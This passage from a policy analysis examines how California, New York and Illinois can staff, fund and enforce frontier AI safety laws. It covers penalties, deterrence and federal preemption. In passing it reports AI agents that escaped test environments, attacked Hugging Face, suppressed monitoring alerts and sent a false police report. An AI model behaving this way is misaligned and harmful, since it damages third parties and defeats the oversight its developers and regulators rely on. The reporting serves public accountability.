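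The Department of Justice is better placed because its lawyers already sue companies over fraud, pollution and monopolies. Another of its funding requests gives a rough idea of what eight positions can do. To go after illegal online gambling, the department asked for two lawyers, a secretary and $1.1 million a year, which would also pay for consultants and expert witnesses. It expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, the money for SB 53 would cover two to four cases at once if the department spent all of it on litigation. That is a respectable number for a law that applies to so few companies, though a single case against a company of OpenAI's size could use up the whole budget.

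The department can also find more money when a matter becomes urgent. It projected needing $34 million in 2025–26 for its legal fights with the federal government, up from $20.4 million the year before. Its investigation of OpenAI, in which it has issued a subpoena, could become a similar priority.

The Department of Technology can't punish anyone, but it has the most technical task of the three agencies. Its request covers one information technology manager, who would review the law's definitions every year, follow federal and international standards, consult academics and companies, and act as the main contact for the other agencies. The department must also carry out "technical and risk assessments" of what frontier models could do to California and its residents. This is a lot of work for one manager, even with $360,000 of temporary help, so the manager will probably have to rely on others'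 assessments, including those of the developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York has to set up a new office before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes an "as-yet-unnamed" office that will receive developers' registration statements, review their risk assessments and incident reports, and write a yearly report for the governor and legislature. The office can also adopt rules after inviting public comment, and this rulemaking requires lawyers as well as technical staff.

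Under the final act, the office reviews the risk assessments that developers send it and charges each company a share of the costs. These charges are the "assessments" that the office itself makes. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the act, Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* reported that the office would "assess large frontier developers", which a reader could take to mean that officials would evaluate the companies' safety. Davis Polk's account of the law mentions no requirement for officials to test a model.

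Like California, Illinois gives the job to an agency that handles disasters and homeland security, but the Illinois agency is also responsible for nuclear and radiation safety. Its staff have dealt with companies that run dangerous, highly technical operations, which is useful experience even though reactors have little in common with language models. From 2028, the agency and the attorney general will also receive the yearly audit reports, according to the law firm Cooley, so auditors will do some of the technical work for them.

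### What expertise each task needs

Enforcing a frontier AI law involves several kinds of work, and a lawyer with no technical training can do some of it very well.

| Task | Expertise needed | Access needed | Can the agencies do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a document exists, is on time and covers the required topics | A lawyer or trained clerk | The developer's website and the state's own files | Yes |
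| Compare conduct with the framework | Investigators and lawyers, with an engineer for technical promises | Internal records, messages and witnesses | Partly, if the promise is specific and the state obtains the records |
| Judge whether a test was sound | People who have designed such tests, and specialists in biology or cybersecurity | Full test results, the prompts used and details of how testers set up the model | Only with outside experts |
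| Run a test | A team of engineers and specialists, with enough computing power and a secure place to work | The model itself, sometimes with its refusals removed | No |

Duties to publish a document or meet a deadline are the easiest to enforce. If a developer releases a model without a transparency report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro before SB 53 existed, an official can establish the breach in an afternoon. The same applies to a missing framework or a late registration in New York. These duties matter because outsiders can't examine an unpublished safety plan, but a developer can meet all of them and still test its models badly.

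It is harder to find out whether a developer kept its promises, because nobody outside the company knows to ask. Once a state has a reason to ask, proving a broken promise is ordinary legal work, much like proving that a factory skipped an inspection. If a company cut short the testing it promised, two dates are enough to prove it, and a lawyer can find them in the testers' messages or by questioning the people who did the work.

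Checking other promises requires technical judgment. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a lawyer can argue about what the framework's wording means, but someone has to weigh conflicting test results to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. A state official with no background in the field would have to take the word of OpenAI's experts or find another expert.

An expert needs to see how a test was run to judge it. Irregular, for example, had to restart GPT-5.3-Codex whenever it gave up. A summary could truthfully report that a model failed a test without mentioning that it gave up after one attempt and the testers didn't restart it. An expert would ask for the transcripts, count the attempts, and check whether refusals were scored as failures and whether the testers used the strongest version of the model. SB 53 entitles the Office of Emergency Services to a summary, which needn't include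 any of this information.

Running a test takes far more work. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex, which would take two full-time employees about four months. An agency's employees would also need access to the model, and none of the three acts gives an agency the right to test one.

SB 53 provides for some of the necessary equipment by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. The Government Operations Agency, which handles much of the state's internal administration, estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million. That is almost as much as the combined first-year requests for the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Justice, and it does not cover building the cluster.

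The lack of expertise also affects duties that look purely legal, such as the duty not to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the state can prove the statement misleading by finding an internal message that shows the company knew otherwise, which investigators are good at. The state can also show that the company's tests were too weak to support the claim, but that takes a specialist, and the company can still reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The legal office is therefore much more likely to catch a company that lies than one that sincerely believes a claim its tests don't support.

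Incident reports raise the same problem. When California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported, METR's researchers, who had access that the state did not, were still studying what the agents had done.

Attorneys general can fill some gaps in expertise by hiring experts when a case needs them. Few state lawyers can analyze a drug trial or a bridge collapse, yet states win cases about both. But a state hires an expert witness only once it suspects a breach. A weak test looks normal to a reader who has never run one, so the state needs at least one permanent employee who knows enough to notice the problem. The Office of Emergency Services would probably make the best use of its two positions by hiring people who have tested frontier models, even if they spend much of their time on paperwork.

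### What national bodies can do

Some governments already employ people who test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, both tested GPT-5.3-Codex. California's and New York's agencies could not have run such tests.

These two bodies, however, rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, and neither can fine a company for refusing. Developers have good reasons to cooperate, because they get free advice from skilled testers and can mention the results in their safety reports. Developers also have some control over which version of a model the testers see, and when. An evaluator that expects to need access to the next model may hesitate to publish harsh criticism of the current one.

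The EU AI Office comes closer to having both the powers and the staff. It is part of the European Commission and had about 125 staff in 2025, though they work on AI policy and research funding as well as supervision. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of the most capable models, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and impose fines. It gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use that power.

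| Body | Can test frontier models | Can require access | Can penalize a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, with outside experts | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
| State agencies in California, New York and Illinois | No | No right to test a model | Yes, mainly through the attorney general |

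States that lack expertise could seek it from the federal government. California may share incident reports with federal agencies, and New York may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries, so a state official concerned about one of these documents could ask the federal center for its opinion. This would cost little and keep 50 states from competing for the same few specialists. But the center would not have to reply, and the Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers. Relying on the center would therefore give the federal government some control over how well a state can enforce its own law.

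### Who pays for supervision

California pays for enforcement with general tax revenue, so the two AI-safety posts at the Office of Emergency Services compete for funding every year with other state spending, such as fire equipment and prisons. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on the budget, notes in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's March agenda that the state typically covers the whole cost of regulating an industry by charging that industry fees.

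New York requires each large frontier developer to pay a pro rata share of the cost of administering its act, and Illinois charges similar assessments. Neither state has published an amount. If New York's office cost $6 million a year and six large developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. If the office based the shares on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the bill. A developer that refused to pay would still owe its share, plus a penalty of $1,000 for each day it was late.

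New York divides the office's costs among the developers, so the office's income doesn't fall when they release fewer models, which could well be when they are in trouble and need closer attention. Income from a fee on each sale or filing would vary with the number of transactions. California's firearms bureau, for example, depends on a fee of $31.19 that people pay when they buy a gun. Its revenue reached just over $43 million in 2020–21, when sales were high, but the state now expects about $32 million a year. Spending kept rising, and the main account that supports the bureau is close to insolvency.

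The fee that developers pay is a weak reason to doubt the independence of the office in New York's Department of Financial Services, though critics may reasonably ask whether an agency can be strict with the companies that pay for it. Unlike a company that hires its own auditor, a developer can't switch to a different regulator the next year, and it can't withhold its share to punish the office for an investigation. Banks and insurers already pay for the department's supervision of them in the same way, and the department has imposed large fines on both.

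A better objection to the fee is that few companies will pay it. Thousands of banks, insurers and other financial companies share the cost of the rest of the department, so no single company has much to gain by fighting over its size. If six developers pay for the AI office, each has a strong interest in keeping it cheap, and they can easily coordinate their lobbying. They could accept the fee and still argue that the office needs only three employees. The fee also may not pay for lawsuits. Davis Polk describes it as covering the administration of the act, and New York's attorney general, who would have to sue, has a separate budget.

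California's agencies don't depend on developers for funding, but a governor or legislature short of money can cut their staff positions without anyone outside the field noticing. A fee like New York's, together with a minimum staffing level set by law, would protect enforcement better.

### Who takes the jobs

Funding a position doesn't guarantee a good candidate. California's request for the Department of Justice comes to about $262,500 a year for each position, which has to cover benefits, office costs and any outside help as well as the salary. An experienced AI researcher can often earn more than that at a leading developer, even without counting company shares, which may multiply in value.

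Developers can offer specialists money and the chance to work with unreleased models and a great deal of computing power, while state officials work from summaries. Some specialists will still choose the state because they believe in the work or want a say in how governments treat the technology. It is unclear how many will do so and how long they will stay.

The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others on implementing SB 53, show a few of these moves. Michael Chen, who worked on the report at the University of Oxford, has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the group that wrote the 2025 California report behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. Two other contributors went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds AI safety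 research. Conrad Stosz, the former head of the federal AI center, was already at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory.

The list is too short to prove a trend, but Chen's move is encouraging because California has hired someone who spent months thinking about how to carry out this law. The agency asked for two positions, so one good recruit makes a large difference and one resignation could remove half of the expertise.

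The moves to developers are harder to judge. They can help safety, since companies need people who understand what regulators want and why. But they also risk regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid making enemies there, and one who has just come from a developer may share its view of which risks are serious. Even officials who don't plan to leave may adopt the companies' assumptions if they get all their information from companies.

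This last kind of capture seems the most likely under the three state laws. The developers define the dangerous capabilities, design the tests and write the summaries. An official with no independent source of information will gradually learn to think about risk in their terms. Barring officials from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave the agency would do nothing to prevent this, and it might deter good candidates. Giving officials evidence from independent testers, academics and whistleblowers would help more.

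### Can the agencies learn?

Agencies often begin with little knowledge of what they regulate. New York's Department of Financial Services had supervised the finances of banks and insurers for years before it adopted cybersecurity rules for them in 2017. Those rules included a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, as the RAISE Act does. The department created a cybersecurity division in 2019 and has since fined companies for breaking the rules. Its officials could do this without elite hacking skills, because they needed only to know what competent security looked like and recognize when a company fell well short of it.

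This is the strongest precedent for the RAISE Act, and it makes New York's choice of agency look much less odd. But the department had two advantages in regulating banks that its new office won't have with AI developers. Its examiners could already go into a bank and inspect its records. And by 2017 thousands of companies had spent years dealing with cyberattacks, so the department could borrow established standards and compare one bank with another. There are only a few frontier developers, and they disagree about how to measure the risks. Officials can learn from experience only if they see enough of what happens inside the companies, so the office's power to require more reporting matters more than its initial size.

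California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The office was investigating xAI at the time and had recently helped to oversee OpenAI's corporate restructuring, after which it told OpenAI that it had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products. Lawyers who have studied a developer's structure and dealt with its executives are better prepared for a case against it under SB 53.

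Much of the program's work may have little to do with catastrophic risk. In the same interview, Bonta spoke about chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. These serious harms have identifiable victims, and a prosecutor can explain them to a jury. If an attorney general has to choose, they may well pursue such a case rather than a dispute over how a company tested an unreleased model.

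No law requires the program Bonta created, so a successor could close it. A bill, SB 69, would have made the program mandatory. According to CalMatters' summary, it would have required the department to set up a dedicated team, hire or train legal and technical staff, consult academics and other agencies, and report to the legislature every year. A committee stopped the bill from advancing in August 2025. The provision on technical staff was the bill's most useful feature, because if the department filled eight new positions entirely with lawyers, it would depend on outside experts for half of the tasks in the table above.

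Governor Newsom responded to the 2026 break-ins by bringing in outside experts. On 18 September he ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. Five days later, less than eight weeks before the deadline, he announced the experts who would help, in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The quick appointments suggest that a state can recruit outside advisers at short notice when the public is paying attention. They are weaker evidence that it can staff the daily work of reading reports, when such experts will not be on call.

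According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the order also directed the agencies to consider proposals that included placing independent verification organizations inside developers' laboratories and requiring safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments to meet standards that such an organization considers adequate. Private specialists would do the technical tasks that the agencies can't, and state officials would act on the findings. None of the listed proposals would add a technical position to a state agency.

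California's system of verifiers and AI auditors will take time to set up, even on the governor's faster schedule. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported that the order was meant to speed up the two new laws on verifiers and auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organizations must meet and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register of auditors. The second deadline is more than 14 months after the order, while OpenAI took about five months to get from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

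The state can't hand all of the technical work to outside verifiers, because the Government Operations Agency has to write the criteria for verifiers and decide which organizations meet them. If its officials can't tell a rigorous test from a superficial one, they may approve verifiers who lack that ability too.

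## How a suspected breach becomes a penalty

An official, an employee or an outside verifier may discover a breach, but under SB 53 only a court can impose a penalty, and only the attorney general can ask for one.

Suppose an employee tells the attorney general that a developer has cut short the tests promised in its framework. His office must first find out whether the tip is true. SB 53 gives it no special investigative tools, but California's general law lets it issue a subpoena before filing a lawsuit, ordering the company to hand over documents or answer questions. The office doesn't need proof of a breach to issue one, but the inquiry must be lawful and the questions relevant to it. If the company sends too little, the office can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. It can also sue and use discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and let its witnesses answer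 questions under oath. The company can still withhold its lawyers' advice and ask the judge to keep trade secrets out of the public file.

At trial, the state has to show that the breach more likely than not occurred, which is easier than proving a crime. If it succeeds, the judge sets a fine. Many civil cases end earlier in a settlement, in which the company pays and accepts conditions, usually without admitting that it broke the law. If a judge approves the conditions, a company that later breaks them is disobeying a court order.

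### Who may sue

The penalty clause, California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), lets only the attorney general bring these cases. Neither Hugging Face nor a local prosecutor could have sued OpenAI under it. A single enforcer can develop a consistent reading of an untested law, and developers don't have to fear lawsuits from competitors. But an attorney general who is busy, cautious or friendly to the industry may not sue, and nobody else can recover the fine.

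Employees can bring their own cases over retaliation. An employee who wins can recover legal fees from the company, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the remedies as limited to those fees and court orders, although employees may also be able to claim damages under older labor law.

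More plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It is open to the attorney general, some local prosecutors and anyone who has lost money or property through such a practice. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents from several companies, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits are asking for a court order, not money. They will first have to show a loss of their own, which will be difficult because the agents attacked other people. They have a reasonable argument, since California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can count staff time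 as a loss if it had to divert that time to fight a harmful practice.

### What the state must prove

In any SB 53 case, the state must first show that the law covers the company by proving the company's revenue and the computing power used to train its model. What else the state must prove depends on the breach.

| Breach | What the state must prove | Useful evidence | The developer's likely answer |
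|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate document | The document was due, and the developer didn't publish or send a compliant one | The company's website and the state's files | The model was not new or substantially modified, or the document covers the topic |
| False or misleading statement | The statement was materially false or misleading and concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Test results, internal messages | The company made it in good faith, and it was reasonable |
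| Unreported incident | The event fits one of the four statutory categories, and the deadline passed | Activity logs, the time of the first alert | The event falls outside the definition, or the company had not yet discovered it |
| Broken framework | What the framework required, and what the developer did instead | The framework, test records, witnesses | The text means something else |

The word "compliant" in the penalty clause means that a developer that publishes a framework but leaves out a required topic has still broken the law. The state would have more trouble penalizing a developer whose framework covers every topic badly, because SB 53 doesn't define how well a topic must be covered.

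The good-faith defence covers a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable. For example, a company might announce that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. If its staff concluded this after careful tests and an outsider later proves them wrong, the defence should protect the company. If an executive sincerely believed the claim but the company's own biologists had called the tests too short, the statement was made in good faith but may not have been reasonable. If the company knew the claim was false, the defence doesn't apply.

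Most disputes would probably be about whether a developer's testing was reasonable, because there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough. A developer could point out that its competitors test no longer than it does. If courts accept that defense, competition that shortens everyone's tests will also lower the legal standard. Courts don't have to accept it, because American judges have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless.

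The act's good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a developer that skips a promised test because it honestly misread its own framework has still failed to comply with it. Its honesty might reduce the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation. In a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's account of what it meant to write would therefore matter mainly as evidence of what the framework's words mean.

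### What a court can order

The penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. It doesn't let a judge delay a release, withdraw a model, order the tests that the developer skipped, or award compensation to a victim. Officials also have no license to revoke, because developers don't need one.

This gap is worse because the state may first learn of a dangerous model on the day the developer releases it to the public. If the developer also publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copied them before the state has drafted a complaint. Even a power to stop releases would be of little use without some advance notice.

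Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the legislature chose not to give officials a veto they lack the expertise to use. An official who wrongly blocks a release could keep a useful medical or security tool from the public for months. Older laws give judges broader powers. A court can order a company to stop a harmful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, or to remove a danger to the community under public nuisance law. California is now using both laws against OpenAI. To stop a release under either law, the state would have to persuade a judge quickly, with incomplete evidence, that the danger justified an order.

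### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. He described the subpoena as additional questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball similarly reported that it sought more detail on the models' security (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

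Bonta's announcement referred to a developer's "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks but named no statute as the basis of the subpoena. His office was already monitoring the industry's compliance with California law generally. It also had a separate relationship with OpenAI through conditions it negotiated when the company restructured in 2025. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta called the matter "a top priority" and said his office was looking at Anthropic too.

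OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to giving the California attorney general's office information about the incident and describing the steps it had taken since (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" his investigation. He says the company had supplied some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes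 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office, during its inquiry, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company itself disclosed, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so the inquiry may have revealed incidents that OpenAI had no duty to report.

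The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public. He says the company gave assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This resembles a breach of a framework under SB 53, but the complaint uses it to support a claim of deception.

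The older law has several advantages for the state. Bonta doesn't have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident, which the Office of Emergency Services had already doubted. He only has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, whether or not OpenAI intended to deceive them. The law also has no exemption like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith. A breach of another statute can also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim.

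The nuisance claim is less conventional. The state must show that OpenAI's conduct affects a considerable number of people, and it argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. There is some precedent for applying this old doctrine to modern business. In 2017 a California appeals court held that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes despite knowing it was harmful. But lead paint was in thousands of houses, while the Hugging Face attack did limited damage to one company. OpenAI can also argue that testing a model's hacking ability is useful because defenders need to know what attacks to expect. Bonta answers that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a secure environment.

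Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That is a better argument for a rule covering all developers than for dismissing the case. If the problem was well known, OpenAI had more reason to prepare for it.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's report that agents working inside it were able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. As in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's openness about these problems may count against it.

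The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine the two named defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business, $2,500 each per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court left in place about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, where misleading communications were counted individually. Even so, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models may be a bigger threat to the company than the fines.

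In early December 2026, there was still no reported ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The suit may help Bonta get the documents he wants, since OpenAI will have to answer his demands under a judge's supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that his office was also asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

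No penalty under SB 53 had come to light by then, 11 months after the law took effect.

### When breaking the rule pays

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever it expected to gain more than it would lose:

G > p × n × F + R

G is the gain from the breach, p the chance that the state detects and proves it, n the number of violations, and F the fine for each. R stands for the other losses the company expects, such as lost customers, lawsuits and delays.

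SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

Suppose a company of this size skips some promised tests, and releasing its model sooner raises one week's revenue by 1 percent, or about $12.5 million. If the breach amounts to five violations and the state has a one-in-five chance of proving them, the expected fine is 0.2 × 5 × $1 million, or $1 million. Apart from the revenue figure, these inputs are illustrative, not estimates of what Anthropic or anyone else would do. The table shows how large R must be to cancel the gain under different inputs.

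| Case | p | n | Maximum fine per violation | Expected fine | R needed to cancel a $12.5 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 5 | $1 million | $1 million | $11.5 million |
| Only one violation | 0.2 | 1 | $1 million | $0.2 million | $12.3 million |
| Certain detection | 1 | 5 | $1 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Many violations | 0.2 | 63 | $1 million | $12.6 million | None |
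| New York's higher fines for later violations | 0.2 | 5 | $1 million, then $3 million | $2.6 million | $9.9 million |
| The $10 million cap in an earlier draft of SB 53 | 0.2 | 5 | $10 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| EU cap of 3 percent of yearly turnover | 0.2 | 1 | $1.95 billion | $390 million | None |

With only five violations, SB 53's fines are smaller than the gain even if the state is certain to win. The table also makes the laws look stronger than they are because it assumes the highest possible fine each time. The New York row also assumes that a court would count the second to fifth violations as later violations, even though the state proved all five in the same case.

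Under the European cap, the expected fine exceeds the gain because the cap rises with the company's turnover. The EU uses worldwide turnover from the previous financial year, which may be far below the current rate for a fast-growing company. But even with turnover of $6.5 billion, a tenth of the figure used here, the expected fine would be $39 million, about three times the gain.

The gain is as uncertain as the chance of detection. If the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, the gain falls to $5 million, which is still five times the expected fine in the starting case. A release that beats a rival's could be worth far more. If it raised revenue by 10 percent for two weeks, the expected fine would match the extra $250 million only if the company committed 1,250 violations.

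The number of violations is partly a legal question, since SB 53's penalty clause doesn't define a violation. If a developer skips ten tests that its framework promised for one model, a court could count one violation or ten. A misleading claim might count once, or again each time the company repeats it. Early cases will therefore matter a great deal, even if the fines are small. A pattern of breaches would also make the state more suspicious of the company, which raises p for the next breach.

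Other losses can outweigh all of this. They usually follow only if the breach becomes known, so R is the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss. If the chance of exposure is one in five and the loss would be $57.5 million, the expected loss is $11.5 million, just enough to cancel the gain in the starting case. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $57.5 million in less than eight hours, and it could lose that much if a few large business customers left.

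OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that such losses can be large. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused training, strengthened its safeguards, and was sued by California and four nonprofits. Defenders of a low cap can argue that a developer with this much at stake doesn't need a billion-dollar fine to behave. But these losses followed an attack on another company, which disclosed it. People won't leave a developer over a shortened test they never hear about. R is therefore likely to be smallest for hidden breaches that have not yet hurt anyone, where deterrence depends mostly on the fine.

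If better detection raises the chance of being caught from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected fine in the starting case rises only from $1 million to $2.5 million, while the expected loss from exposure rises from $11.5 million to almost $29 million. On these figures, the state would do more good by learning of breaches sooner than by doubling the fine. Even a small fine can matter, though, because a court's finding that a company lied about safety would alarm customers and investors more than a newspaper report that the company denies.

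Raising the cap alone could also weaken developers' frameworks, because larger fines for breaking a promise give developers more reason to promise less. If skipping a promised test could bring a $1 billion fine, developers might write frameworks that name no particular test. Higher fines would work better alongside a minimum standard that applies whatever a developer's framework says. Under the current law, they would be better suited to misleading statements and unreported incidents, because the statute itself defines the duties involved.

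The formula also leaves out executives who want to follow the law whatever it costs and engineers who would refuse to sign a false report. A legislator can use it to see how much the law depends on such people when the fine is small.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

A developer can also challenge a penalty by arguing that the state had no power to impose it. The Trump administration has encouraged that argument since December 2025. The executive order that created the task force against state AI laws also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state AI laws.

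Neither measure cancels SB 53. A federal statute or a valid federal regulation can override a conflicting state law, but the president can't repeal a state law by order. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this point against the order, and his group argues that the commission lacks the authority too. Their case against the order is strong. The commission's theory is slightly stronger than the case for the order because it relies on an existing federal statute, but a court would still have to find a real conflict between that statute and a duty to publish safety plans.

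So far the pressure has had more effect in legislatures, as in Colorado, than in court. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". California is less likely to give way, but a smaller state may decide that copying SB 53 isn't worth a fight with the White House.

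A company could raise two constitutional objections of its own. One is that a state may not compel it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled subjects such as hate speech, because the law forced them to express views on controversial questions. SB 53 mostly requires facts about a company's safety practices, which courts give states more freedom to demand. But a developer might argue that its judgement of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is also an opinion on a controversial question. This objection is a much greater threat to the duty to publish than to the ban on misleading statements, because the Constitution doesn't protect a business that deceives its customers.

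The other objection is that one state may not regulate business across the country. This objection weakened in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. It is weaker still if California brings a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco. New York and Illinois would have to defend rules about work that mostly happens elsewhere.

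Congress could settle the matter but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against such a freeze, and Fiefia later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

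The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is narrower. It would displace the kinds of duties that the three frontier laws impose but preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, which appear to include the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. If it passed, California could lose the power to enforce much of SB 53 and still continue its case against OpenAI, although it could no longer rely on the displaced duties.

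Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, now wants to let states keep laws with stronger protections, so somebody would have to decide which laws qualify. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would not qualify if Congress chose 72 hours, but Illinois' yearly audit might. If federal law overrode a state rule, the state's attorney general could no longer enforce it, and enforcement of the federal rule would depend on powers and staff that Congress has not yet provided.

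Industry groups want one rule for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for small businesses. This is a serious objection to many state AI laws, but it applies less to these three, which are nearly alike and spare small companies the heaviest duties. The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure covers all such laws and depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

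The elections of November 2026 made a broad federal override of state laws less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Those majorities are too small to overcome a presidential veto without Republican votes, so a bill that protects stronger state laws may also fail. The roundup also relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. On the panel that Keith covered, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

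## What self-certification has achieved in other industries

Whichever government enforces the frontier AI laws will depend on developers to plan and check their own safety. Older industries have worked this way for decades, with very uneven results. Fourteen US states made factories write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, and pollution fell. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed. Volkswagen ran the official pollution tests on its own diesel cars and rigged them to pass.

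In these cases, a government agency could check at least some of the company's work, so they are not pure self-certification. The cases show what such checks require to be of any use.

### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

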